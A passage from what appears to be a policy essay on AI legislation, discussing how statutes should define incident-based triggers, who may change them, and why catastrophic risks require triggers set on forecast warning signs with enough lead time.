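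A legislature can prevent most of this by putting the first definition in the statute. The regulator could add new kinds of incident by regulation, as LawAI wants, but only the legislature could remove one or raise the threshold. Any change should apply from the next counting period, and results under both the old and new definitions should be published together for at least a year.

The hardest failure to fix is a trigger that fires only after a catastrophe. Counting incidents works for break-ins, because most of them do limited damage, but not for catastrophes. Acting on warning signs partly solves this, if it leaves enough time for the law to start working. Suppose a duty takes 12 months to have any effect, and a single model can arrive seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did at exploiting software flaws. The trigger then has to fire when the trend puts the dangerous capability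 about 19 months away. Forecasts that far ahead will often be wrong, so some of the resulting laws will come too early. If a danger might come without warning, no trigger will help, and legislators have to decide using current estimates of the risk.
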